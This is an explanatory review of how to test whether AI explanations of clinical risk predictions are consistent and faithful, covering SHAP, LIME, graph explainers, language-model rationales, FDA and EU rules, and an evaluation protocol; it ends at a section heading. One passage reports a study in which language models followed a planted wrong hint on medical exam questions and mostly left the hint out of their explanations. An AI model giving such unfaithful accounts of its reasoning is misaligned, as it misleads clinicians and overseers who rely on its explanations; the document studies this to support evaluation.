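# Evaluating the consistency and faithfulness of AI explanations for health-risk predictions

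## Risk predictions, their explanations, and what the tests ask

A clinical risk prediction is an estimated probability that a patient will have a stated outcome within a stated time, such as a hip replacement within five years. AI systems now compute these estimates from health records, and many also explain them. An explanation is whatever the system offers as the reasons for one prediction, such as a ranking of risk factors, a highlighted part of a graph, or a paragraph of prose. Researchers who evaluate these explanations often check two properties. Consistency is how far explanations of the same case agree. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the prediction. Neither property guarantees the other. For example, a program that printed "age, weight, blood pressure" under every prediction would be perfectly consistent, but a doctor would learn nothing about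 the model from it.

In *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records*, for example, Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026) used the first 18 months of records from 2,489 young people with type 2 diabetes at Texas Children's Hospital to predict seven outcomes at month 24. The outcomes included hypertension, which 8.9% of the patients had, and dyslipidemia (unhealthy levels of fats in the blood), which 58.7% had. For each patient, the output is a probability for each outcome, which the explanation has to account for.

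### Three families of prediction model

Many clinical models, such as logistic regression and random forests, use a table with one row per patient and one column per measurement. Others keep the order of events and treat the record as a time series. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the neural networks used for time series into recurrent models, which update a running summary visit by visit; attention-based models, which weigh all visits against one another; and hybrids of the two.

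Graph-based models predict from linked items. In *Explainable temporal graph-based CNNs for predicting hip replacement risk using EHR data*, Hancox, Wong and colleagues (2026) represented each patient's primary-care history as a graph in which the nodes are clinical codes (a diagnosis, a prescription) and the links record the number of days between visits. One sample patient had five codes over four visits, and the model's estimated risk of a hip replacement within five years was 0.89. *Graph-Enhanced Disease Trajectory Discovery and Temporal Endpoint Forecasting* (2026) distinguishes other kinds of clinical graph: ontology graphs of curated relations between medical concepts, graphs that link similar patients, and graphs that record which diagnoses tend to follow which.

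Language models can also make the prediction themselves. Palacios and colleagues built Cedar, which gives a general-purpose language model the child's record and returns a probability along with the record values behind it. They compared it with trained models using AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing). Cedar averaged 0.815 over the seven outcomes, against 0.700 for the table models and 0.656 for the time-series models. But the confidence intervals of Cedar and the best trained model overlapped on every individual outcome except dyslipidemia.

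### Four forms of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients calculate these numbers in quite different ways.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP scores a feature by measuring how much the prediction changes when that feature is added to each subset of the other features, then taking a weighted average of those changes. Each subset's weight is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly that subset comes before the feature being scored. The features' contributions add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction.

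Suppose a model's average predicted risk is 10%. Knowing only a child's HbA1c (a blood measure of recent glucose levels) raises the prediction to 20%, knowing only body-mass index raises it to 14%, and knowing both raises it to 30%. HbA1c adds 10 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 13. Body-mass index adds 4 or 10, so its value is 7, and together they account for the 20-point rise. With dozens of features, there are too many subsets to run them all, so the software samples some of them. Most models also cannot handle missing inputs, so the software fills the gaps with values from other patients.

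*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a prediction for one patient by fitting a short linear formula that approximates the model near that case. The software makes altered copies of the case by switching features off at random and runs the model on each copy. It then fits the formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. In a flu prediction, for example, sneezing and headache might count towards flu and the absence of fatigue against it.

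*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. The method moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline input to the patient's values and averages how steeply the model's output responds to each feature along the way. Multiplying each average by the feature's total change gives that feature's contribution. The contributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the baseline and the patient, so the explanation depends on the baseline.

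For a graph-based model, the explanation is often an explanatory subgraph, which contains the nodes and links that matter most for one prediction. In a graph neural network, each node combines messages from its neighbours with its own state and repeats this at every layer, so the prediction depends on routes through the graph as well as on single inputs. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) gives every link a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights so that the weighted graph still gives the original prediction while a penalty keeps their total small. It drops links with low weights, and a similar mask selects a few node features.

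A path, such as a chain of diagnoses leading to the outcome, is the simplest kind of subgraph. *Graph-Enhanced Disease Trajectory Discovery and Temporal Endpoint Forecasting* points to a trade-off between explicit paths and hidden numerical summaries of the graph. A hidden summary can improve predictions, but it doesn't show which path is active for a given patient. An explicit path is readable but may be unreliable if there is little evidence for its links.

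A rationale is an explanation that a language model writes in ordinary language for its own prediction. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) distinguishes rationales that the model writes after answering from step-by-step reasoning that it writes beforehand. Although the same model produces the prediction and the reasons, the way it generates text does not guarantee that the reasons describe how it reached the prediction.

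A language model that had no part in the prediction can also write the explanation. One model estimates the risk, SHAP or a similar method gives each input an attribution score, and the language model turns the scores into a paragraph for the clinician. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, examined reports of this kind on progression from mild cognitive impairment to Alzheimer's disease within 36 months, and found that the scores can be faulty or the language model can misreport sound scores. When Kamalov withheld the results of scans and other tests from the prediction model, between 12% and 23% of the total attribution was still assigned to those tests, depending on how the software filled in the missing results. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), two small language models gave the right direction for a factor's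 effect only 71% to 76% of the time, much less often than the larger models.

Fluent writing by itself adds little to an explanation's usefulness. Hong and Roth measured how much an explanation helps a judge model predict another model's answers to new questions about a Wikipedia passage. Explanations that used a fixed template to name the most influential sentence raised the judge's accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points across three small open models. When a language model rewrote the attributed evidence in smoother prose, the gain was about 2 percentage points.

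### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausibility from faithfulness, a distinction that Kamalov and others now use. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. As an example of plausibility without faithfulness, they describe a separate text generator trained on explanations people have written. Its output resembles those explanations, but nothing ties it to the model that made the decision.

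Something similar happens when a language model explains itself. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions, each with an added hint naming a wrong option. The models chose the hinted option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude did about half the time.

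A faithful explanation can also look implausible, though this case is less familiar. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the outcome. If a model relied on that number, an explanation that ranked "patient ID" first would be faithful, even though it would look absurd to any doctor. It would also be more useful than a sensible-looking list, because it would reveal that the model will fail on new patients.

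Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, even though the highlighting shows nothing about how the model reached them.

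The Cedar study shows how easily these properties can be confused. Only 4 of the 70,246 values that Cedar cited failed to match the chart, so it copied accurately. Two endocrinologists who saw only its evidence and reasoning arrived at its prediction in about nine cases out of ten, so the rationales were easy to follow. They were just as easy to follow when Cedar was wrong. On 29 of its 31 errors, at least one of the two specialists made the same wrong prediction. None of this establishes that the cited values drove the predictions. Palacios and colleagues tested that separately with masking tests, in which they removed cited values and ran the model again.

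Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of what the model computed, so it will always misdescribe the model's behavior on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or group of inputs.

### Four kinds of consistency

"Consistent" means little until one adds across what: repeated runs, rewordings or small changes of input, explanation methods, or models. (Lundberg and Lee also list "consistency" among the properties of SHAP, but they mean a mathematical condition: if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, its score must not fall.)

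Repeated runs differ because many explanation methods involve chance. LIME draws its altered copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting its explanations adds uncertainty that users should not overlook. Graph explainers may start from random link weights, as *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) describes. Language models normally sample their words, and *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that with such models some of the Shapley value's guarantees hold only in certain implementations.

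Explanations change much more between runs in some systems than in others. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compared the factors that language models cited when they answered the same clinical questions several times. The Jaccard overlap (shared items divided by all the different items in both lists) ranged from 0.027 for GLM-4.7 to 0.143 for GPT-4o-mini, so most of the cited factors changed from run to run. *NEURON* (2026) describes a clinical system in which a language model narrates SHAP values, and its narratives mentioned essentially the same factors in all 30 runs. This is probably because NEURON's model works from a list that hardly changes, while a model writing its own rationale selects its factors again in each run. Agreement between runs shows little more than that the explanations aren't random, since a model can repeat the same faulty attribution in every run.

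Some tests check for sensitivity to details that should not matter by making a small change to the input, such as rephrasing a note or shifting a laboratory value within its measurement error. Evaluators have to read the explanation together with the prediction. Many of these tests assume, as Jacovi and Goldberg spell out, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If the prediction stays the same and the explanation changes, the explanation is suspect. If both change, the explanation may be accurate and the model may be at fault. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* describes a case in which a model changed its diagnosis on one of three paraphrases with identical clinical content. That is a problem with the model even if each of its rationales was faithful.

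Explanation methods can also disagree about the same prediction from the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often encountered such disagreement. The data scientists checked for it by comparing the top features, their order, and whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction. All but one thought the raw numbers could not be compared, because a LIME coefficient and a SHAP value measure different things.

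Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs. The baseline is 0 and 0, and the actual input is 1 and 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. The first input is always the smaller along the straight line between these points, so integrated gradients credits it with the whole rise. The Shapley calculation changes the inputs from their baseline to their actual values one at a time and averages over both orders. The output rises only when the second change is made, whichever input that is, so each input gets half the credit. Both calculations are correct, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them somewhat subjective.

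Explanation methods can disagree much more on real data. In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, the highest rank correlation between any two of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance was 0.1086. Part of this disagreement may come from comparing different kinds of measure, since permutation importance is the drop in accuracy over a whole test set when a feature is shuffled. But when methods disagree about the same prediction from the same model, the cause always needs to be found. The methods may define "contribution" differently, use different baselines or draw too few samples, or one of them may describe the model incorrectly. Until the cause is known, a clinician has no good reason to prefer either explanation.

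Explanations of different models may rightly differ. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) traces the idea to Breiman and defines a Rashomon set as all the models whose error is within a small tolerance of the best model's. In kidney disease, for example, laboratories calculate the estimated filtration rate from blood creatinine, so one model can rely mainly on the rate and another on creatinine. The two can be equally accurate and have different explanations that are both faithful. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) points out that SHAP and LIME describe only the model they are applied to. *Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model* compared SHAP rankings from eight models of acute kidney injury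 and found correlations from 0.42 to 0.92.

*Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* sets a stricter standard. It treats an explanation as clinically trustworthy only if it holds when the model changes, because a clinician with two equally accurate models and two conflicting rankings cannot know which one reflects the biology. This is a reasonable requirement for claims about the disease, but the wrong test of whether an explanation is faithful to its own model. Sundararajan and colleagues require identical attributions for two networks only when the networks give identical outputs on every possible input, which is a much stronger condition than equal accuracy. In the type 2 diabetes cohort, the errors of Cedar and the trained models correlated at only 0.12 to 0.17, against 0.63 between the best table model and the best time-series model. Since Cedar erred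 largely on different patients, there is little reason to expect its explanations to match those of the trained models.

*Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) treats a relationship that holds across every model in a Rashomon set as strong evidence of a real biological or psychological trend. This inference needs care, because models trained on the same records can all learn the same accidental pattern, such as a patient ID that happens to predict the outcome.

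## Published standards for evaluating medical AI explanations

Evaluators of AI explanations can start from several published documents. Since mid-2025, researchers have produced a framework for medical images, a checklist that draws on clinicians' views, and a review of rubrics for scoring language models' clinical reasoning. Regulators have separate rules about what a clinician or patient must be able to find out. None of these documents sets a pass mark for consistency or faithfulness, and they sometimes use the same word for different things.

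### The FDA researchers' framework

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose four criteria for explanations of medical images. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, but they state that the paper gives their own views, not agency policy.

The first criterion, consistency, is how similar an explanation stays when the input changes slightly, for example through noise or a small rotation. It does not cover whether explanations stay similar across repeated runs or different models. Plausibility is how closely the explanation matches what experts would identify. Fidelity here means faithfulness. Usefulness is whether the explanation helps a clinician do a task better or faster.

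Lago and colleagues recommend applying the criteria in that order, mainly to save effort. The first three need only stored data, while usefulness needs medical professionals, so evaluators can discard poor explanations before involving clinicians. But if evaluators judge plausibility before fidelity, they may reject an implausible explanation, like the one that ranked "patient ID" first, that would have exposed a faulty model. Elsewhere in the paper, Lago and colleagues advise evaluating the two properties independently, which is safer.

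The results go on a scorecard with a descriptive half and a quantitative half. The descriptive half identifies the explanation method and its software version, the intended audience, the task and the model. It also lists the method's assumptions and known failures, and describes how the developer validated it. The quantitative half gives the scores on the criteria. Lago and colleagues set no thresholds, because they expect acceptable scores to differ between tasks and types of image.

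The researchers tested the first three criteria on a neural network that detects breast lesions. They used 150 mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. The images were synthetic, so the researchers knew exactly where each lesion was. They compared two methods for drawing heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the model's output. Eigen CAM finds the dominant patterns in the network's internal feature maps. Ablation CAM removes parts of the network one at a time and records how much the output changes.

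When the researchers changed the X-ray dose or rotated the images, the network's accuracy stayed stable, but the similarity between the old and new heatmaps fluctuated noticeably. Ablation CAM's heatmaps overlapped the true lesions significantly more than Eigen CAM's. To test fidelity, the researchers randomized layers of the network and, separately, masked the region each heatmap highlighted. The network's accuracy fell when they masked Ablation CAM's region but not when they masked Eigen CAM's, which suggests that the network hardly depended on the region Eigen CAM highlighted. The researchers did not test usefulness.

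One of Lago and colleagues' illustrations is harder to accept. Masking the highlighted region left the prediction unchanged but greatly altered the heatmap, which they count as a sign of higher fidelity. The simplest conclusion from the unchanged prediction is that the model did not need that region. They do acknowledge a related difficulty, that masking can reduce accuracy for reasons other than a change in the model's reasoning.

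Much of the framework also works for health records. The four criteria and the scorecard need little change, and Lago and colleagues give a non-image example in which a plausible explanation of heart-disease risk might feature high blood pressure and cholesterol. Their overlap measure for heatmaps, intersection over union, is the same calculation as Jaccard overlap, so it also works on two lists of risk factors. Their other similarity scores compare pixels and have no direct equivalent for health records. Small changes to a note or laboratory value would replace image rotations.

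The fidelity tests carry over unevenly. Lago and colleagues describe four:

- Randomize the model's parameters. An explanation that stays the same cannot depend on anything the model learned.
- Apply the explanation method to a transparent model, such as a decision tree, and compare the explanation with the tree's known logic.
- Delete one feature at a time. The feature with the top rank should change the output most.
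- Delete features cumulatively, in order of importance or in reverse, and follow the output.

All four suit models that use tables of patient data. Randomizing parameters requires access to the model's weights, which the developers of closed language models don't provide.

The biggest difference is that explanations of risk predictions have no ground truth to be checked against. A synthetic mammogram has a lesion in a known place, but nobody can identify the correct reasons for one patient's 0.89 risk of a hip replacement. Evaluators therefore have to judge plausibility by expert opinion and published evidence.

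### The CLIX-M checklist

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support*, give more weight to what clinicians need ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). They drew the checklist from a qualitative study at the Australian e-Health Research Centre and from recent literature. It has 14 items in four categories:

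- **Purpose** (one item): what the explanations are for.
- **Clinical attributes** (three items): relevance to the task, coherence with medical reasoning, and actionability, all of which clinicians rate on four-point scales.
- **Decision attributes** (five items): correctness, confidence, consistency, robustness and causal validity.
- **Model attributes** (five items): links to the patient's trajectory, bias, troubleshooting, interpretation of the findings, and limitations.

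The consistency item is broader than the FDA researchers' criterion. Brankovic and colleagues ask evaluators to check how much explanations change with the method's design and settings, how far the important features agree across the whole cohort, and whether each feature pushes an individual patient's risk in the same direction. The last check catches disagreements the others can miss, such as when two methods both rank creatinine first for a patient but one shows it raising the risk and the other lowering it.

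The suggested metrics are feature agreement (the share of top features in common), Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, Cohen's kappa, and Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and can handle more than two raters. These scores can mislead if read too literally. One algorithm may emphasize respiratory rate and another oxygen flow, and an item-by-item comparison would count this as disagreement even though both point to the same breathing problem.

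A separate item on confidence covers how stable the importance scores are. The evaluator can resample the data, say 70% at a time, and recompute the explanations, or retrain the model with different random seeds. Both methods produce an average importance and a confidence interval for each feature. Retraining assesses stability more fully, but some of the variation may reflect real differences between the retrained models.

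No item is called faithfulness, and the two that seem closest, correctness and causal validity, measure something else. Correctness is the fraction of explanations that match a ground truth, where one exists. Brankovic and colleagues connect it with clinical causes, which makes it closer to plausibility. For causal validity, they suggest comparing the explanation with a causal baseline, using absolute error, reciprocal rank (which rewards placing the right factor near the top), Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau. This tests whether the cited factors cause the disease, so a faithful explanation would score badly if the model relied on a factor that is only correlated with the disease. A developer could therefore complete all 14 items without testing whether the explanations reflect the model.

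Brankovic and colleagues recommend that dashboards show clinicians only highly relevant, actionable variables. They give length of stay as an example of a less useful variable, since it can signal a higher risk of deterioration but clinicians can't act on it. If length of stay drove a prediction and the dashboard left it out, the clinician would see an unfaithful explanation even if the underlying attribution was accurate. Evaluators should therefore test both the displayed list of variables and the full one.

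Brankovic and colleagues call CLIX-M provisional. They plan to refine it through a Delphi process, in which a panel of experts reaches consensus over several rounds.

### Rubrics for language models' clinical reasoning

Neither document covers written rationales in any detail. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026; revised 1 October 2026) reviews tools that might fill that gap. It covers instruments for assessing medical trainees, benchmarks for clinical language models, and general methods for scoring long answers. It compares these tools against six dimensions of clinical reasoning: summarizing the patient's problem, following events over time, choosing between diagnoses and treatments, expressing uncertainty, responding to a changed fact, and faithfulness.

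No tool covers all six. Revised-IDEA, a rubric for doctors' admission notes, measures how well a writer summarizes the problem and justifies a diagnosis. Raters who use it agree well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.84 (1 would be perfect). TIMER-Eval tests whether a model keeps events in the right order, but not whether it recognizes that a later entry replaces an earlier one. MamaBench contains 217 pairs of maternal and child health cases in which one changed detail alters the correct diagnosis.

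Faithfulness has the weakest coverage, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to how rubrics work. Tools for assessing trainees generally treat what a person writes as a meaningful account of their reasoning, but evaluators can't assume that of a language model. A checklist can verify that a rationale is correct and complete, but not that it played any part in producing the model's answer. They conclude that to test faithfulness, the evaluator has to change something and see whether the output changes. They recommend doing this in a separate experiment alongside the rubric.

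The argument is convincing for rationales, where the evaluator has only text to go on, but it is too strong as a rule for every model. With a logistic regression, an evaluator can compare the explanation directly with the formula, much as in the FDA researchers' test on a transparent model. An intervention alone also doesn't establish whether an explanation is faithful. Jiang and colleagues point out that a changed output does not prove the original explanation was faithful. Removing one reasoning step may have no effect because the remaining text repeats the same information.

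The review includes one clinical study that made such an intervention, by Afolabi and colleagues on medical exam questions. They planted hints and also deleted reasoning steps one at a time. Deleting a step changed the answer only about 10% of the time. The review may have missed other studies, because a single reviewer screened the literature and did not keep a complete search log. It does not include the masking tests on Cedar, the diabetes system, in which the researchers removed record values instead of reasoning steps.

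Jiang and colleagues also advise evaluators who use a language model as the rater to report agreement corrected for chance. They cite an audit of 21 such raters in which raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than the corrected figure.

### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

In the United States, an explanation can affect whether the FDA regulates a product. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is its current final guidance on which decision-support software counts as a medical device. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a consultancy's transcript of the latest version, dated 29 January 2026. By law, software for health professionals is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals, and it must work from medical information, such as clinical guidelines or a patient's test results. It must also support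 the professional's judgment without replacing it, and let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. It also recommends that the output give relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected values. These recommendations are not binding, and developers can meet the condition in other ways.

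In one FDA example, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules for a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, provided the tool meets the other conditions. If the same tool predicted an event in the next 24 hours, it would remain a regulated device. The FDA reasons that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the prediction, so a better explanation would not help. In another example, the FDA treats software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram as a device because it does not adequately disclose its inputs, the details of its datasets or the key variables behind each recommendation.

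The FDA guidance gives developers a reason to display key variables, but it contains no test of whether those variables drove the output. It mentions usability testing, which can show whether clinicians understand an explanation, but a plausible but unfaithful list of variables could pass that testing.

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret their output. Where applicable, a system's instructions must also describe any capability to provide information that helps explain its output. The article does not require explanations to be tested for consistency or faithfulness.

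It also does not apply yet, because an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because of product-safety laws, including those on medical devices. A type of system already on the market by then generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission may also limit Article 13 for some products if other laws already give equivalent protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones.

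The second provision, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*, gives people significantly and adversely affected by a decision the right to ask the organization that made it to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers only uses listed in Annex III, so it does not apply to a risk calculator that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. The general starting date in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* is 2 August 2026, and none of the exceptions names Article 86. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, so the right's practical effect before then is unclear. Other transparency duties have applied since August 2026, but the European Commission describes them as duties to disclose and label AI, and they do not require reasons for a prediction.

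Reporting guidelines list what research papers should disclose, so following one does not show that an explanation passed any test. TRIPOD+AI covers studies of clinical prediction models that use regression or machine learning, and TRIPOD-LLM covers studies that use language models. Brankovic and colleagues find that TRIPOD+AI does not fully address how researchers should evaluate explanations or how clinicians should use them, and they wrote CLIX-M partly for that reason.

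### What the standards leave to the evaluator

The largest gap is in comparing explanations from different kinds of model. One system might rank risk factors, another might highlight part of a patient graph, and a third might write a paragraph. The metrics in CLIX-M need two lists of features, and the overlap scores in the FDA researchers' framework need two heatmaps of the same image. Before using either, an evaluator has to translate all three explanations into the same items from the patient's record, and none of these standards gives a procedure for doing so.

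| Standard | What it fixes | What it leaves to the evaluator | Comparison across kinds of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lago and colleagues | Four criteria, their order and a scorecard | Thresholds, choice of metrics, adaptation to health records | No procedure; the examples compare heatmaps from one network |
| CLIX-M, by Brankovic and colleagues | 14 reporting items, with suggested metrics for consistency | A direct test of faithfulness, and cut-offs for each use | Agreement metrics for feature lists only |
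| Jiang and colleagues | Six dimensions of reasoning, and the case for testing faithfulness by intervention | The intervention itself, and a validated rubric for long patient records | Covers language models only |
| FDA guidance | What a clinician should be able to review if software is to stay outside device regulation | Evidence that the displayed reasons drove the output | None |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 86 | Duties to make output interpretable and, for Annex III uses, to explain decisions | How to measure the quality of an explanation | None |
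| TRIPOD+AI and TRIPOD-LLM | What authors should report about a study | The choice of explanation tests and any pass mark | Separate guidelines for prediction models and language models |

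## Writing the evaluation protocol

An evaluation protocol is a written list of the choices that could change a consistency or faithfulness score, fixed before anyone sees a score. Without one, an evaluator who dislikes the first result can try other list lengths or ways of grouping diagnoses until the explanations agree. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, compared SHAP and LIME on census data and put the metrics, thresholds and random seeds in a configuration file before examining the final results.

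### A running example

Three models estimate the probability that an invented patient, a 52-year-old woman without diabetes, will be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes within five years. Each gives about 30%. Model A uses tabular data, and its explanation comes from SHAP. Model B is graph-based and highlights a subgraph. Model C is a language model that writes a rationale.

To compare the three explanations, the evaluator translates them into evidence units, each of which is one item in the patient's record. There are eight units here, and each explanation cites five. The numbers show how each explanation ranks them.

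| Evidence unit | Patient's record | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HbA1c | 6.2% at the last visit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fasting glucose | 113 mg/dL | 3 | – | 5 |
| Body-mass index (BMI) | 33 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Age | 52 | 4 | – | 4 |
| Family history | Mother has type 2 diabetes | – | – | 2 |
| Steroid prescription | Prednisone for six months | 5 | 2 | – |
| Blood pressure | 146/90 | – | 3 | – |
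| Smoking | Current smoker | – | 5 | – |

### Outcome, patients and models

The protocol needs to define the outcome precisely enough for two people to label the same patient the same way, and to set a date after which no record may enter the model. Palacios and colleagues gave their models only the first 18 months of each record and labelled each outcome at month 24 as present, absent or not assessable. They excluded patients whose outcomes were not assessable, and acknowledge that those patients may differ from the ones who were screened.

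It is harder to decide whether to give the model earlier results of the test that defines the outcome. HbA1c helps define diabetes, so it will probably dominate any explanation of diabetes risk. Palacios and colleagues removed such tests from their main comparison, although they warn that a language model may infer the missing result from related ones. In a separate experiment, a language model averaged an AUROC of 0.79 when given only the outcome's history and 0.67 when given only the rest of the record. The running example keeps HbA1c because a doctor would use it, but all three explanations rank it first, so the evaluator should report agreement with and without it.

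Evaluators should test every model on the same held-out patients. Splitting patients at random is simplest, but splitting them by date also tests whether the results hold for newer patients. Explaining the predictions for every patient may take too long. Fan and colleagues estimated that SHAP would take 300 hours for 137,778 patients, so they explained the predictions for about 1,000 chosen at random. A sample weighted towards wrong predictions gives the evaluator more errors to study, but its percentages don't describe the whole cohort. The protocol should include the code that selects the patients. *PyHealth 2.0* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier investigation that found most of the cohorts it examined could not be reproduced.

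A product name is not enough to identify a model. Palacios and colleagues recorded a service identifier, version number and access date for each language model. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues used the ChatGPT website in March 2026 to predict deaths in intensive care after a brain haemorrhage. They could identify the model as GPT-5.3 Instant, but the website did not show the exact version. Running a downloadable model on the hospital's own computers avoids this problem. But if the clinic will use a hosted model, the evaluator should test that model and repeat the test after each update. Patel computed a hash (a short fingerprint) of a trained model's parameters and checked afterwards that it had not changed.

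### Prompts, temperature and repeated runs

The protocol should contain the full prompt, including any examples and background facts. Kuo and colleagues added examples of past patients, all of whom had died. At a cut-off of 50%, the model correctly classified 38% of survivors with these examples, compared with 56% without them.

Some prompts also build in agreement between explanations. In *XAI4LLM*, Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues (2024) tried to improve ChatGPT's predictions of heart risk by telling it which features mattered most to trained models. This is reasonable if accuracy is the goal, but an evaluator who then compared ChatGPT's explanations with those of the trained models would partly be measuring how much ChatGPT had copied from the prompt.

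Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. At 0, the model picks the most likely next word, which keeps random variation out of masking tests. A consistency test should use the same setting as clinicians will, because that setting affects how much the reasons vary in practice. Palacios and colleagues ran their main prompt at 0, then three more times at 0.7.

Repeated runs show how much an explanation varies when nothing else changes. Patel calls this variation the seed-noise floor and compares every other change against it. For each patient, *n* runs give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of explanations to compare, so three runs give 3 pairs, five give 10, and ten give 45. Pairs from the same patient are not independent, so Patel calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole cases.

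The evaluator should use the same random seeds for both conditions in a comparison, such as the original and the masked record, so that less of the difference comes from chance. To measure the noise floor, the evaluator must vary the seeds between runs. This makes the floor a strict standard, so a small real effect may fall below it.

### List length, masking and the random baseline

Longer lists overlap more by chance, so the protocol should fix how many items to compare. Cedar cited about 30 values per case, and Palacios and colleagues tested the top 1, 3, 5 and 10. Chance overlap also depends on the number of available units. Two lists of five drawn from the same eight units must share at least two, and random lists share about three on average (5 × 5 ÷ 8). With 40 units, random lists of five would share fewer than one on average.

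A masking rule states what replaces a hidden item. The evaluator can mark it as unknown, insert a normal or average value, or borrow values from other patients. Marking it as unknown suits language models. Palacios and colleagues did this when they withheld parts of the outcome's history, so that a gap would not look like a normal result. Models that take tabular data often need a value in every column. Patel borrowed values from 40 real people because averaging the numeric codes for occupations could produce a person with no occupation. Any method should hide every copy of the item. If the evaluator masks the latest HbA1c but leaves an earlier result or a diagnosis of prediabetes, much of the information remains.

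The change threshold is the smallest change in the prediction that counts as an effect. Palacios and colleagues used 0.10, or 10 percentage points. This works for mid-range risks but not for rare outcomes, because a patient with a predicted risk of 8% cannot drop by 10 points, whatever the evaluator masks. Evaluators could instead use a proportional change, a change that crosses a treatment cut-off, or a threshold based on noise. Patel called a change large if it exceeded 95% of the changes between repeated runs. A noise-based threshold separates real effects from chance, but only a clinical threshold shows whether an effect is big enough to matter, so evaluators have good reason to use both.

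A random-explanation baseline repeats each test with randomly chosen items. When Palacios and colleagues masked Cedar's top-ranked items, they also masked the same number chosen at random from the items available for that patient, and averaged the results over 20 draws. An explanation method can fail to beat this baseline. Fan and colleagues found that LIME did worse than random highlighting in three of nine comparisons.

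The running example uses these settings:

| Decision | Setting |
|---|---|
| Outcome and window | New type 2 diabetes diagnosis within five years, with no records after the prediction date |
| Patients | 500 random held-out patients, the same for all models |
| Models | Exact version and access date, plus a hash for models A and B |
| Prompt and temperature | One fixed prompt, at temperature 0 for masking and the clinic's setting for consistency |
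| Runs and seeds | Ten runs per patient, with seeds listed in advance |
| Items compared | Top five of eight units |
| Masking | Values from real patients for A, deleted nodes and links for B, "unknown" for C |
| Change threshold | 5 percentage points, or the 95th percentile of run-to-run change if that is larger |
| Random baseline | 20 random sets of five units per patient |

### Translating explanations into evidence units

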